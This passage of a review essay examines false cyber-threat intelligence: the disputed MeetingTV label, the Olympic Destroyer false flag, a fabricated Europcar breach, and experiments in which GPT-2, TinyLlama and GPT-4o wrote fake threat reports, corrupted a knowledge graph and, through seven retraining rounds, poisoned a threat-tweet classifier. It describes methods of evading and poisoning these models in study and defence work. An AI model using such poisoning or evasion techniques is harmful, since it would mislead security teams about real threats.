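Koi's correction changed one web page, and in late July 2026, more than five months later, CyberInsider still described zoomcorder.com as a front for the campaign. By early June, some vendors had lowered MeetingTV's rating from malicious to medium risk, but others had not, according to scans that Axios reviewed. Asokan (2026), in *Palo Alto-Owned KOI Security Accused Of Publishing AI Hallucinated Findings*, names Verizon, Avast and Cloudflare among the companies that MeetingTV says blocked it.

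Before suing, MeetingTV asked Koi to contact the other vendors. Robertson also approached many of them himself. He said that there are hundreds of lists and that it is unclear which businesses rely on which security company. According to him, most vendors either did not reply or indicated that their business customers would expect the block to stay. Vendors do have an incentive to keep blocks in place, because a vendor that lifts one too early may have to explain an intrusion to a customer, while keeping one too long mostly harms someone who isn't a customer.

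In the STIX format for sharing threat data, only the creator of an indicator can mark it as revoked. If another company turned Koi's prose into a STIX indicator, that company is the creator, and it would have to notice Koi's note and revoke the indicator. A pipeline that fetches each article only once will miss a note added later.

An expiry date, which STIX also supports, needs no such cooperation. If every vendor had dropped the domain after 30 days unless someone reconfirmed it, the blocks would have ended on 29 January, two weeks before Koi's correction. But real threats can last far longer than 30 days. One DarkSpectre domain that WhoisXML API examined was active as early as February 2017 and as late as December 2025. Vendors would also need to decide what counts as reconfirmation, since a copy such as the UAE advisory contains no new evidence.

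Retelling a story can add new errors. ThreatCluster's *MeetingTV Sues Koi Security Over AI-Generated Espionage Claims* (2026), a machine-written summary of news about the lawsuit, dates Koi's report to December 2022 and the complaint to March 2023, both three years too early. It also states as fact that an AI system generated Koi's report. A pipeline that collected the summary would take in these errors even though no attacker planted them.

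### Malware built to point at the wrong group

MeetingTV's complaint describes recklessness, whereas the makers of the Olympic Destroyer malware intended to deceive. The malware disrupted computer systems at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018. Parts of it resembled the work of several known hacking groups, and researchers variously suspected North Korea, China and Russia.

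The strongest clue was the Rich header, a record of how a program was built that Microsoft's programming tools leave inside it. The header exactly matched one in a file from Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea, and Kaspersky's researchers at first took this as a sign that Lazarus was responsible. They then found that the header listed programming tools from the late 1990s, although the program relied on components from a much later version. Someone had copied the header from the Lazarus file to frame the group.

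Kaspersky published this finding on 8 March, so the false trail had misled some analysts for up to four weeks. US officials had told The Washington Post in February that they blamed Russian military intelligence. In October 2020, the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks including this one.

The deception was only about who was responsible. The malware's file hashes and behaviour were real, so a blocklist built from them would still have worked. But a knowledge graph that stored the link to Lazarus could have led defenders to prepare for the wrong group's next move. Choosing trustworthy sources would not have prevented this, because the false evidence was in the malware itself and an honest laboratory would have accurately reported the match with Lazarus.

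### A breach that apparently never happened

In late January 2024, a user of a hacking forum offered to sell the data of more than 48 million customers of Europcar, a car-rental company. A threat-intelligence service noticed the offer and alerted Europcar, which compared the seller's sample with its own records. Within days, Europcar told journalists that the advertisement was false because the number of records was wrong and none of the email addresses in the sample were in its database. Some of the street addresses did not exist, and postcodes did not match.

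Europcar thought the seller had probably generated the data with ChatGPT. Troy Hunt, who runs the breach-notification site Have I Been Pwned, also thought the data was fabricated but doubted that ChatGPT was the source. Some of the email addresses were real and had appeared in earlier breaches, and people were inventing breaches long before chatbots existed. As in the MeetingTV case, the claim that AI was to blame got much of the attention, though nobody proved it.

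The conclusion that there was no breach rests mainly on Europcar's word, and companies have an interest in denying breaches. But outsiders could see many of the faults in the sample. The false claim lasted only a few days because Europcar had the records to test it. MeetingTV was in a weaker position because Koi held the analysis behind its label.

### The record of confirmed attacks

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker poisoning a machine-learning CTI pipeline. To confirm one, investigators would have to show that someone planted false material on purpose, that a model learned from it or accepted it, and that the model's output changed as a result. Each known incident lacks at least one of these elements.

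| Incident | Planted on purpose? | Model misled? | Effect on defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeetingTV's domain | No evidence of this | Alleged, not proven | Blocked domains, cause disputed |
| Olympic Destroyer | Yes | Not shown | Wrong suspects for up to four weeks |
| Europcar | Yes, according to the company | Unknown | An alert and an investigation |
| Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal | Unknown | Claimed, not measured | One family looked more active than it was |

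The Europcar case is the closest in form to poisoning, because an intelligence service passed an invented post to a defender as a warning. But the seller probably wanted money or attention, and it isn't known whether the service used machine learning to find the post.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because victims rarely disclose them, as Shafee and colleagues point out, and may not recognise them. A planted falsehood that gets through looks like an ordinary mistake, and the source of a mistake can be hard to establish even when everyone knows about it, as with the MeetingTV domain. The lack of disclosed cases isn't evidence that the attacks are common, either. The incidents show that false intelligence can reach defenders within days and that a wrong label can persist for months after it has been corrected. None of them included measurements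 of a model before and after someone fed it false reports, so evidence of how such reports affect models has to come from experiments.

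## Fake threat reports written by GPT-2 and shown to security analysts

In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write fake threat reports. Ten security professionals tried to tell the fakes from real reports and did no better than chance. The researchers also fed one fake into a knowledge graph. Several later studies of machine-written threat reports build on this experiment.

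### Training the model

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. OpenAI trained it on eight million web pages, which contain little detailed threat intelligence, so Ranade and colleagues fine-tuned it by continuing its training on specialised text. They used the smallest public version, which has 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

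Their corpus consisted of 1,000 articles from the news site Krebs on Security, 16,000 CVE records of software flaws and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. Another version of the paper, which Ranade and colleagues prepared for a 2021 conference, lists only 500 news articles, from two outlets, but gives the same training time and final score, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

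The researchers trained the model for 23 hours, then gave it the first sentence of a real report and let it continue for up to 500 words. The opening named a real group, product or incident, and the model continued with text typical of such reports. One fake correctly described APT41 as a state-sponsored espionage group but placed it in Moscow instead of China. Another named a real WordPress plugin but gave the wrong version number and the wrong kind of attack. A reader who doesn't already know the facts is unlikely to notice such errors, because a wrong country or version number looks as plausible as the right one.

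The researchers chose the topic of each fake report but not the errors in it. An attacker who wants defenders to believe something specific would need more control over the text.

### What ten professionals decided

The judges worked at US defence contractors and had 2 to 30 years of experience, 15 on average. The researchers divided 56 real texts, and the 56 fakes that GPT-2 had written from their first sentences, into two sets, each half real and half fake. They put each real text and its fake in different sets so that no judge could compare the two. Each judge labelled one set, alone and without a search engine, for a total of 560 judgements.

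| | Judged true | Judged fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real texts | 206 (73.6%) | 74 (26.4%) | 280 |
| Generated texts | 220 (78.6%) | 60 (21.4%) | 280 |
| All texts | 426 | 134 | 560 |

The judges were right 266 times, or 47.5%. The paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8%, which doesn't match its own table.

The professionals accepted almost 79% of the fakes as true, along with 74% of the real texts. The first figure alone doesn't show that the fakes persuaded them, since someone who labeled every text "true" would accept 100% of the fakes. The five-point difference is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that the fakes were more convincing than real reports. But there is no sign that the professionals could tell the two apart, since the texts they called true were real only 48% of the time.

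The researchers wrote in The Conversation that the results surprised them. They found that the fakes the judges caught had more language errors than the fakes that passed. Most of the fakes connected unrelated products and attack methods, but the judges tended to accept them if the sentences were well formed, which suggests that they relied more on the writing than on the content.

The judges could not use search engines, but an analyst at work could look up APT41 and learn within a minute that it is Chinese. The experiment therefore tested whether a fake looks right on first reading, not whether it would survive a check. However, the judges knew they were looking for fakes, so they had more reason to be suspicious than an analyst with a long queue of alerts.

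Ranade and colleagues also didn't include any fakes written by people, so their results can't show whether a language model deceives better than a human would. Chen and Shu made that comparison for misinformation in general in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023). They found that machine-written falsehoods can be harder for both people and software to detect than human-written ones with the same meaning.

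### Whether the fakes were well written

The 2021 study reports only one automatic score, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. The fine-tuned model scored 35.9, so on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 36 equally likely words. Lower scores are better, and Ranade and colleagues call this a strong result even though they cite a score of 24 for GPT-2 before fine-tuning. The two scores were probably measured on different texts, in which case comparing them means little. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts real reports, so it can't show how well written the fakes were.

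The human results partly make up for the lack of an automatic score, since they show that the fakes were good enough to convince experienced readers who couldn't look anything up. But they don't show whether the fakes varied or kept repeating a few phrases, or whether GPT-2 had copied passages from its training data. Copying would matter because a copied passage may be true, and a judge who accepted it would still be counted as deceived. The paper reports no fact-check of the 56 generated texts.

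A later study from Jiangnan University, *GLM-Based Fake Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence Detection Models and Algorithms* (2025), applied automatic measures to the fakes themselves. The fakes scored 0.931 out of 1 for overlap with real reports in single words, but only 0.263 in sequences of up to four words. This suggests the model used the field's vocabulary without copying many whole phrases. The researchers concede that these scores don't measure how deceptive a text is. To measure that, they asked ten practitioners to label 15 real and 15 fake items, and the practitioners were right 58.7% of the time.

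### One fake in a knowledge graph

For the last part of the experiment, Ranade and colleagues used a fake article about the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-monitoring product. The real article reported that security experts had taken over a domain the attackers relied on and turned it into a "killswitch" against them. The fake started with almost the same headline but described the killswitch as a service that involved a malicious user clicking an icon.

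The researchers ran this text through an existing pipeline that builds knowledge graphs. Its first model picked out the entities. It labelled "SolarWinds hack" as a campaign, and "clicks an icon" and "connect the service" as attack patterns. A second model then examined pairs of entities and proposed relations between them, which gave two new triplets:

- (SolarWinds hack, uses, clicks an icon)
- (SolarWinds hack, uses, connect the service)

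The graph already listed Orion as a tool, malicious code as an attack pattern and a simple password as a vulnerability, all taken from real reports. The new triplets didn't overwrite these entries or formally contradict them, since a campaign can use many attack patterns, so a check for logical conflicts inside the graph would have found nothing. But the triplets conflicted with the facts, because the malicious code arrived in a software update and the attack did not depend on anyone clicking an icon.

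The researchers then queried the graph for campaigns that had used the icon-clicking pattern, and it returned the SolarWinds hack. When they queried it for the hack's attack patterns, it returned four, two from real reports and two from the fake one.

The demonstration shows that a single false text can corrupt a graph's answers, but it doesn't measure a loss of detection. The paper's abstract lists the corruption of other AI-based defence systems among the attack's effects. However, the researchers did not connect any such system to the graph, generate alerts, or count how many intrusions a detector missed before and after the poisoning. They also chose the fake themselves and put it directly into the pipeline, so the demonstration does not show how often fakes would get through.

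"Clicks an icon" is also too vague for a useful detection rule, and an analyst might well find it odd. The Jiangnan researchers produced more plausible errors when they poisoned a graph about the hacking group Ocean Lotus. Their fakes placed the group in Russia, added the United States and Iran to its targets, and linked it to a non-existent software flaw, "cve-2018-71". A simple format check would reject that identifier, because real ones have at least four digits after the year, but it would not catch the false location or targets.

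Ranade and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also replace names or addresses in a generated text with chosen ones. Other researchers have since optimised attacks on reasoning over knowledge graphs.

### Later tests with people

Fake reports from newer models are no easier to spot. For *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* (2025; Chen and Shu's paper has nearly the same title but not the subtitle about threat intelligence), Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a large language model on security data and recruited crowdsourced annotators. They conclude that people could not distinguish the generated reports from genuine ones, whatever their background in computer science. A computer science background is not the same as years of threat hunting, so this is weaker evidence about professionals than the 2021 study. The researchers also tested existing misinformation detectors on the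 reports as a baseline, and published their dataset because no public one existed for fake threat intelligence.

In *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025) fine-tuned TinyLlama, a small open model, on a desktop computer with one graphics card. They selected 50 of its most realistic texts, added 50 real ones, and showed all 100 to 11 cybersecurity students and 10 professionals. On average, the participants accepted 57.3% of the generated texts and 57.2% of the real ones.

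The participants' average accuracy was 49.95%, with a standard deviation of 5.08 percentage points. If 21 people had each judged 100 texts by tossing a coin, the expected standard deviation would be 5 points, so there is no sign that the average concealed a few skilled participants. The best score, 61%, came from a student.

Because the researchers picked the most realistic texts, these figures apply to an attacker who discards poor drafts. An attacker who published everything the model wrote would probably do worse. The Jiangnan study selected its items at random, which may be one reason its practitioners did slightly better than chance.

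### What software can detect

Pietrzak and colleagues gave the same 100 texts to four general-purpose language models and to a detector they had trained themselves.

| Judge | Generated texts caught (of 50) | Real texts accepted (of 50) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 people, on average | 21.3 | 28.6 | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 33 | 52% |
| Llama 4 | 20 | 46 | 66% |
| The researchers' detector | 50 | 34 | 84% |
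| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39 | 46 | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46 | 41 | 87% |

Without any special training, two of the general models did far better than the professionals, and all four are now old. So the texts can contain clues even when people can't tell them apart.

The specialised detector caught all 50 fakes but also labelled 16 of the 50 real texts as fake, for an accuracy of 84%, compared with 98.5% on test data similar to its training data. The 84% probably overstates how well it would do on new texts. An earlier version had labelled all 100 texts as fake, apparently because they were short. The researchers then added a second model for short texts and chose the length at which to switch partly by looking at the results on these same 100 texts.

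In *A Web Semantic Mining Method for Fake Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence*, Li, Yu and Zhao (2024) developed a detector for fakes in open-source communities, where anyone can post. They produced the fakes with a generative adversarial network, in which one model generates texts, another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and the two improve by competing. Their separate detection model was right 96.1% of the time. According to Pietrzak and colleagues, its F1 was 96.9% for generated reports and 88.4% for real ones.

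Li and colleagues argue that older checks don't work well against such fakes. Some score a report on a few features chosen by experts, which is fast but ignores most of the text. Others compare the report with several sources, and their accuracy falls when those sources are wrong or out of date.

### Machine-written and false are different things

In these experiments, people wrote nearly all the real reports and a model wrote the fakes, so a detector can score highly by recognising a model's style, without learning anything about whether a report is true. Pietrzak and colleagues suggest that the larger language models may have succeeded because of their background knowledge, which would mean they detected some false claims. The accuracy figures alone don't show whether this is the case.

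AI authorship isn't evidence of an attack, because honest companies also write with AI. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) mentions the use of language models to generate threat-intelligence reports, and *HalluCVE* describes their use for security advisories. Both warn that the models can add plausible errors, so AI authorship may be a reason to check the facts.

Suppose a pipeline collects 1,000 reports, 400 of them written by AI. Twenty reports are false, ten written by AI and ten by people. A perfect detector of AI authorship flags all 400 AI-written reports. It catches half of the false reports, but 390 of its flags are on true ones, so its precision for falsehood is 2.5%. It would also miss any 2018 report that wrongly blamed Lazarus for Olympic Destroyer, since analysts wrote those in good faith.

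The Jiangnan detector's mistakes point to a similar problem. It rejected a real warning about threats to critical infrastructure, apparently because it gave no details, and accepted a fake one about an imminent attack on power systems. Vagueness may be a reasonable sign of a poor report, but many real early warnings also lack detail.

Even specialists can mislabel true reports as fake. One of Li and colleagues' examples of fake intelligence is a January 2024 claim that hackers had stolen data from Procter & Gamble and the city of Toronto through a flaw in GoAnywhere, a file-transfer product. In March 2023, Procter & Gamble had confirmed such a theft, and Toronto had confirmed a theft of files from its transfer system. The claim may have had the wrong date, but the thefts were real. A detector trained on data that labels such a report "fake" learns to reject a true one.

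A system has to compare a report's claims with outside evidence to detect falsehood. Janku, Xiao and Caris built a tool that does this, VeraCTI, which they describe in *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*. It extracts a report's main claims, searches the web for articles that support or contradict them, and looks up the indicators in services such as VirusTotal. A language model then combines the results into an estimate of how likely the report is to be false or misleading.

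The researchers tested it on 50 authentic reports, 50 generated ones and 50 authentic ones in which they had altered important details by hand. The F1 score was 0.90 for the authentic reports, 0.95 for the generated ones and 0.79 for the altered ones. The altered reports, which were the hardest to classify, come closest to testing for falsehood separately from authorship, because people wrote them and most of their content is true.

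Outside evidence can also be false. The tool would count a planted VirusTotal label as confirmation, and might count an article that repeats the report, unless it also traced where each source got its information. Reports about new threats give defenders the most lead time, but VeraCTI wrongly flagged some genuine ones because few other sources had covered those threats yet.

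## A threat-alert classifier retrained on fabricated posts

VeraCTI and similar tools judge one report at a time. But some pipelines also learn from what they collect, so a fake that gets through can affect how the software treats genuine warnings later. Shafee and colleagues tried to measure this effect in *False Alarms, Real Damage* (revised January 2026). They deceived a classifier that picks out security-related tweets, then retrained it on the texts that had deceived it. After seven rounds, it missed about half of the genuine security tweets.

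Few researchers have run such tests. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) surveys a group of studies that used language models to gather public intelligence automatically, none of which tested the software on manipulated content.

### The classifier and its tweets

The experiment used 31,281 tweets from November 2016 to March 2017 and from June to September 2018. People had labelled 11,074 of them as relevant to the security of an organisation's computer systems and the other 20,207 as irrelevant.

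The classifier comes from the same Lisbon laboratory. *Cyberthreat Detection from Twitter using Deep Neural Networks* (Dionísio, Alves et al., 2019) describes it as a convolutional neural network. It turns each word into a list of numbers, then slides windows a few words wide along the tweet and calculates how well the words at each position match patterns it learned in training. It keeps only the best match for each pattern, wherever it occurs in the tweet, and uses these matches to compute the probability that the tweet is relevant. Imitation may work on it partly because a few phrases that fit the patterns can decide the result, even if the whole tweet makes no sense as a warning. The pipeline strips out links beforehand, so the classifier has no information about where they lead.

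In tests for three companies, which included later tweets and new accounts, the 2019 system accepted 94% of relevant tweets and rejected 91% of irrelevant ones on average. It collected tweets only from chosen accounts and kept only those that mentioned products the company used. An attacker would therefore first have to take over a chosen account or get its owner to repeat a fake post. Shafee and colleagues drop the restriction to chosen accounts to study what happens when a pipeline draws on unverified sources.

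### Writing and screening the fakes

The researchers made one imitation text for each of the 11,074 security tweets. One model identified the words that mattered most in a tweet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote a text of similar form about something unrelated to security. GPT-4o needed only instructions, whereas Ranade and colleagues had to fine-tune GPT-2 to produce their fakes. The researchers did not use two versions of the open model LLaMA 3 because their texts were repetitive and unrealistic.

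The researchers revised the instructions over several cycles and ran the output through the target classifier each time. Three security professionals then each reviewed a third of the texts and discarded a total of 1,340 that did not look like security content, which left 9,734.

### What the 97% measures

Of the 11,074 texts that GPT-4o wrote, 1,340 were discarded. The classifier accepted 9,402 of the remaining texts and rejected 332, a false positive rate of 97%. The paper also gives a figure of 85%, which includes the discarded texts in the total. The 97% figure applies to an attacker who has people to discard poor drafts. Neither figure applies to an attacker who posts everything, because some of the discarded texts might also have deceived the classifier.

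Used as a classifier, GPT-4o accepted 75% of the texts, although it had written them itself. The later GPT-5-mini accepted 68%. The Lisbon classifier had accepted 87% of the texts written with the first version of the instructions, and GPT-4o had accepted 51%.

On ordinary tweets, such filters rarely accept unrelated posts as threat-related. Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2024), in *Evaluation of LLM Chatbots for OSINT-based Cyber Threat Awareness*, ran several chatbots and a closely related Lisbon classifier on the same 31,281 tweets. The Lisbon classifier accepted 456 unrelated tweets and GPT-4 accepted 444, about 2% in both cases.

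The instructions that produced the fakes had been tuned on the Lisbon classifier, so the 97% rate applies to an attacker who can test drafts on the target or a close copy of it. The chatbots' rates better indicate how the fakes would perform against a filter the attacker could not test against.

Not every acceptance was necessarily an error, either. The professional reviewers had kept only texts that looked like security content to them, so a classifier that accepted one was agreeing with their first impression. The study counts this as a mistake because GPT-4o had been told to write about something else. For a chatbot, whether an acceptance is an error also depends on the question it was asked. In the 2024 tests, Shafee and colleagues asked only whether a sentence was related to cybersecurity, and a notice about a server upgrade arguably is.

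A narrower question might give a different result. Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, had language models accept a tweet only if it named a specific threat that an analyst could act on, and reject uncertain cases. They did not test this approach on imitation texts. It should help against imitations that name no specific threat, but not against false reports that do.

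Shafee and colleagues argue that tweets are the worst case for an attacker because they are too short to hold much convincing detail. For the revised paper, they added texts of up to 1,000 characters from AnnoCTR, a collection of annotated threat reports. They found the same pattern in its short and long texts as in the tweets, and the two datasets together run from 2016 to 2024, so they conclude that the weakness doesn't depend on the length or age of the tweets. The AnnoCTR tests extend the evasion result beyond tweets, but not the retraining result, which comes from the tweets.

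OpenAI has since released much stronger models than GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, and the 75% and 68% figures are weak evidence of how well the newer models would work as filters. The seven-point difference between the two doesn't establish a trend, because the models differ in size as well as age. Attackers can also use the newer models to write better fakes.

### Two ways to make a flood

Flooding requires many texts, which the researchers produced in two ways. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to paraphrase each security tweet ten times. They also used a set of rules to replace the names of organisations, products, versions and types of attack in real tweets with others of the same kind.

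| Texts | Number | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation texts after screening | 9,734 | 9,402 | 97% |
| Paraphrases of real tweets | 110,740 | 97,865 | 88% |
| Real tweets with names replaced | 23,547 | 19,266 | 82% |

Only the first row shows classifier errors, because the texts in the other rows really are about security. The classifier accepted those other texts less readily than genuine tweets, based on the related classifier's 94% acceptance rate for genuine tweets in 2024. A flood of posts therefore needs to evade the classifier only if it consists of imitation texts.

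If all these texts arrived with the genuine tweets, about 137,000 alerts would reach the dashboard, and roughly one in 13 would be genuine. That would probably overwhelm a team that reads every alert. But the test covered only the classifier, so it didn't measure how long analysts would take or how many real threats they would overlook.

Some pipelines would also reduce the flood of tweets before anyone saw it. SYNAPSE, an earlier system from the Lisbon laboratory, groups related tweets, so ten paraphrases of one tweet might appear as a single item. Tweets with replaced names would be harder to group because they seem to describe different flaws. The study comes closest to testing false threats with these tweets, since replacing a product's name can turn a true warning into a false one.

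### Seven rounds of retraining

The researchers simulated poisoning through the feedback loop using the 9,402 imitation texts that had passed both the reviewers and the classifier. They added these texts to the training data in seven batches of varying size and retrained the classifier after each batch.

The paper lists the number of errors in each round as well as precision, recall and F1, so readers can check the rates against the counts. The counts are consistent with a test on all 11,074 security tweets. In round one, the classifier missed 734 of them and found the other 10,340, so its recall was 10,340 / 11,074 = 93%. It also wrongly accepted 638 unrelated texts, so its precision was 10,340 / (10,340 + 638) = 94%. Each pair in the table shows the reported figure first, then the one recalculated from the counts.

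| Round | False examples so far | Security tweets missed | Unrelated texts accepted | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 734 | 638 | 93% / 93% | 94% / 94% | 0.935 / 0.938 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 921 | 910 | 92% / 92% | 92% / 92% | 0.920 / 0.917 |
| 3 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 890 | 90% / 91% | 91% / 92% | 0.905 / 0.914 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 1,508 | 1,500 | 85% / 86% | 85% / 86% | 0.860 / 0.864 |
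| 5 | 7,242 | 750 | 1,000 | 77% / 93% | 79% / 91% | 0.783 / 0.922 |
| 6 | 8,734 | 3,876 | 2,399 | 65% / 65% | 75% / 75% | 0.696 / 0.696 |
| 7 | 9,402 | 5,537 | 2,373 | 49% / 50% | 69% / 70% | 0.573 / 0.583 |

In six of the rounds, the counts match the reported scores to within about a percentage point. In round five, they imply a recall of 93% and a precision of 91%, far above the reported 77% and 79%. A different test size can't explain the gap, because at the reported recall, 750 missed tweets would mean that the classifier correctly identified about 2,500 relevant ones, while at the reported precision, 1,000 false positives would mean about 3,800.

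The round-five counts are probably wrong, because the reported rates fit a steady decline. To produce those rates, the classifier would have had to miss about 2,550 security tweets and wrongly accept about 2,270 other texts. If the counts are right, the classifier almost recovered in round five and then collapsed in round six. The series starts and ends the same either way, but which figures are right affects whether a team would have had any warning.

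A smaller oddity is that the counts in the last two rounds give almost exactly 65% and 75%, then exactly 50% and 70%. This could be a coincidence, or someone may have calculated the counts from rounded rates.

### How much poison it took

If the classifier trained on the whole dataset, the false examples by the end made up 9,402 / (31,281 + 9,402) = 23% of its training data and 9,402 / (11,074 + 9,402) = 46% of the examples labelled as security-related. If the researchers kept some tweets out of training, both shares were higher.

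| False examples | Share of all training data | Share of security-related labels | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.6% | 4.3% | 0.935 |
| 4,500 | 12.6% | 28.9% | 0.905 |
| 9,402 | 23.1% | 45.9% | 0.573 |

The middle row suggests that the classifier tolerates a lot of poisoned data. More than a quarter of its security-related examples were false, yet F1 was only three points lower than in round one. An attacker needs far more texts here than in some attacks on language models, which require only a few hundred documents.

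Kurniawan and colleagues provide some independent evidence of this tolerance. They had the language model Llama 3.3 label 11,451 tweets and trained four small security models on the uncorrected labels. In a check against human labels, about 9% of the tweets that Llama marked as relevant were not, which would mean nearly 700 false examples in the training data. The four models still reached F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.93, between one and just over two points below the same models trained on a smaller set of human labels. An attacker, though, can choose false examples that do more damage than Llama's ordinary mistakes.

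### Why the collapse is hard to interpret

The table has no row for a classifier retrained without poison. The nearest substitute is the related classifier that Shafee and colleagues reported in 2024, which missed 700 security tweets, wrongly accepted 456 others and had an F1 of 0.947. That F1 is about one point better than in round one, but the two networks differ in design, so the first 500 fakes may not have caused the difference. A better control would be to retrain the same classifier seven times with genuine tweets added instead of fakes.

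The damage also wasn't proportional to the number of fakes added. The classifier missed only 79 more tweets after round three added 3,000 fakes, but 1,661 more after round seven added 668. There may be a threshold beyond which the classifier fails quickly. But the paper gives only one result per round, and training the same neural network again can produce different results, so part of the change could be chance.

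The classifier became stricter over the rounds of retraining. It accepted 10,978 texts in round one and only 7,910 in round seven, and recall fell further than precision. This is surprising because each fake is an extra example of something the classifier should accept, so one would expect it to become more permissive, with lower precision and about the same recall.

Shafee and colleagues explain that the mislabelled examples blur the classifier's distinction between the two classes, so that it rejects more genuine tweets. That is possible, but it describes the result more than it explains it. The pattern would be easier to understand if the fakes had been labelled "unrelated" in the training data, because the classifier would then learn to reject texts that look like alerts. But the researchers call the examples mislabelled, which doesn't fit this explanation. Anyone repeating the experiment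 should check the labels first, because recall is the more important of the two rates. As Kurniawan and colleagues point out, a missed threat generally does more harm than a false positive that someone has to review.

### Whether analysts would confirm the fakes

The researchers reused the verdicts of the three professionals who had screened the fakes, rather than having a separate group of analysts confirm alerts before each retraining. They treated every text that had survived the screening as a confirmed alert.

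Shafee and colleagues acknowledge that the result could be biased because the reviewers knew the texts were fake. They explain that they lacked the resources for a second group and were not trying to measure how well experts detect fakes. A bigger problem is that the reviewers decided whether a text resembled security content, whereas an analyst on duty has to decide whether an alert is real and needs a response.

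The size of the effect depends on how many fakes analysts would confirm. If they confirmed one in ten, about 940 would reach the training data, which is between the totals for rounds one and two, when F1 was still at least 0.92. For F1 to fall to 0.573, they would have to confirm all 9,402. At one minute per alert, that would take 157 hours, or about four working weeks, without anyone noticing that the alerts were false.

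An attacker can't easily solve this problem by writing more convincing fakes. A plausible false threat is the hardest text for an analyst to reject, but "security-related" is the correct label for it, so training on it shouldn't teach a relevance filter anything wrong. The texts that can damage this filter are therefore those that a careful analyst can recognize as fake. Shafee and colleagues suggest that enough false threats could still unbalance the training data, but they did not test this.

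An analyst's check protects only pipelines that include one, and Kurniawan and colleagues' method does not. The method is attractive because choosing a labelling model and using it to label all the tweets cost less than $0.70. In a pipeline built this way, a fake would only need to deceive the labelling model, and GPT-4o accepted three out of four imitation texts. Kurniawan and colleagues had a different safeguard, because they collected tweets from 112 chosen accounts of researchers, vendors, agencies and news outlets. A team that used their labelling method but collected tweets from any account would have neither safeguard.

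### From missed tweets to missed attacks

The researchers did not connect the classifier to anything that detects or stops intrusions, so even if the result of round seven is right, it does not mean that an organisation would miss half of the attacks against it.

One reason is that people often tweet about the same threat more than once. For example, Dionísio and colleagues list a flaw in the Apache Tomcat web server that appears in one tweet from January 2017 and another from March. If a classifier misses half of all tweets and its errors are independent, it has a 12.5% chance of missing every tweet about a threat mentioned three times, and about a 3% chance for a threat mentioned five times. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because tweets about the same threat tend to use the same words. A threat is most likely to be missed when only one person has reported it, which is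 also when an early warning is most useful.

Shafee and colleagues accept some of these limits in the revised paper. They write that their success rates may not apply to pipelines that are designed differently or do more than sort texts into two classes. They add that the poisoning attack may fail if an organisation buys its classifier from a supplier that trains it on curated data.

### Fact-checking at intake

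Shafee and colleagues want pipelines to check facts before a text reaches an analyst or the training data. They propose two kinds of checks but tested neither.

One kind of defence checks the source of a post. Software could consider how old the account is, how it behaves, whether it looks automated, and who registered the domains it links to. This could stop an attacker who opens hundreds of new accounts, but it would do little against a hijacked account with a long history of genuine posts. It could also penalise a researcher who opens an account to report a first discovery.

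The other kind compares the text with reference data such as CVE and ATT&CK. An imitation text with an invented CVE number would fail if the software looked the number up. But public databases lag behind Twitter. In one of Dionísio and colleagues' examples, a tweet of 27 March 2017 described a flaw in VMware's software with a severity of 9.9 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database published its entry 73 days later. The tweet gave the number of VMware's advisory, so a tool that also searched vendors' websites could have confirmed the tweet much sooner.

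Real threats sometimes have no official record yet. In August 2018, a Twitter user published a previously unknown Windows flaw with code that exploited it, and according to Dionísio and colleagues, official disclosure followed 16 days later. Their classifier correctly accepted the tweet. A fact-checker that required an official record would have rejected it, although an analyst could have tested the code. Shafee and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that checks go beyond databases and consider whether a claim makes sense and fits the expected timeline. In later work, they plan to combine such tests with a search for confirming sources.

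Even an imperfect fact-checker could protect the training data. Suppose it stops 90% of imitation texts and wrongly holds back 5% of genuine alerts. Only about 940 of the 9,402 fakes would get through, too few to do much damage in this experiment, but about 550 of the 11,074 genuine tweets would be delayed. That delay is worthwhile against a persistent attacker, but not if nobody attacks. Organisations would also weigh it differently. Shafee and colleagues expect national security teams to accept more uncertainty to get early warnings, while banks and hospitals usually prefer verified information.

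They concede that fact-checking is not enough against large numbers of paraphrases, because the claims remain plausible but the wording no longer matches anything on record. A paraphrase of a true tweet is also true, so there may be no false claim to find. Grouping similar alerts seems more suitable.

The researchers also measured how sensitive the classifier's error was to small changes in the input. This sensitivity varied about 14% less for imitation texts than for real tweets, which they suggest could help with detection. But the difference between these two large groups is small, and they didn't show that it can identify an individual fake.

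One suggested defence for long reports is to check each section separately for consistency and factual accuracy, then combine the results, for example by a vote. This suits a report that is false throughout, but works less well against a genuine report in which someone has changed one domain, because nine true sections out of ten would win the vote. A stricter rule would reject any report with a failed section. But if the check wrongly fails 2% of true sections, and its errors are independent, that rule would reject about 18% of entirely true ten-section reports.

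## Poisoned knowledge graphs used for threat hunting

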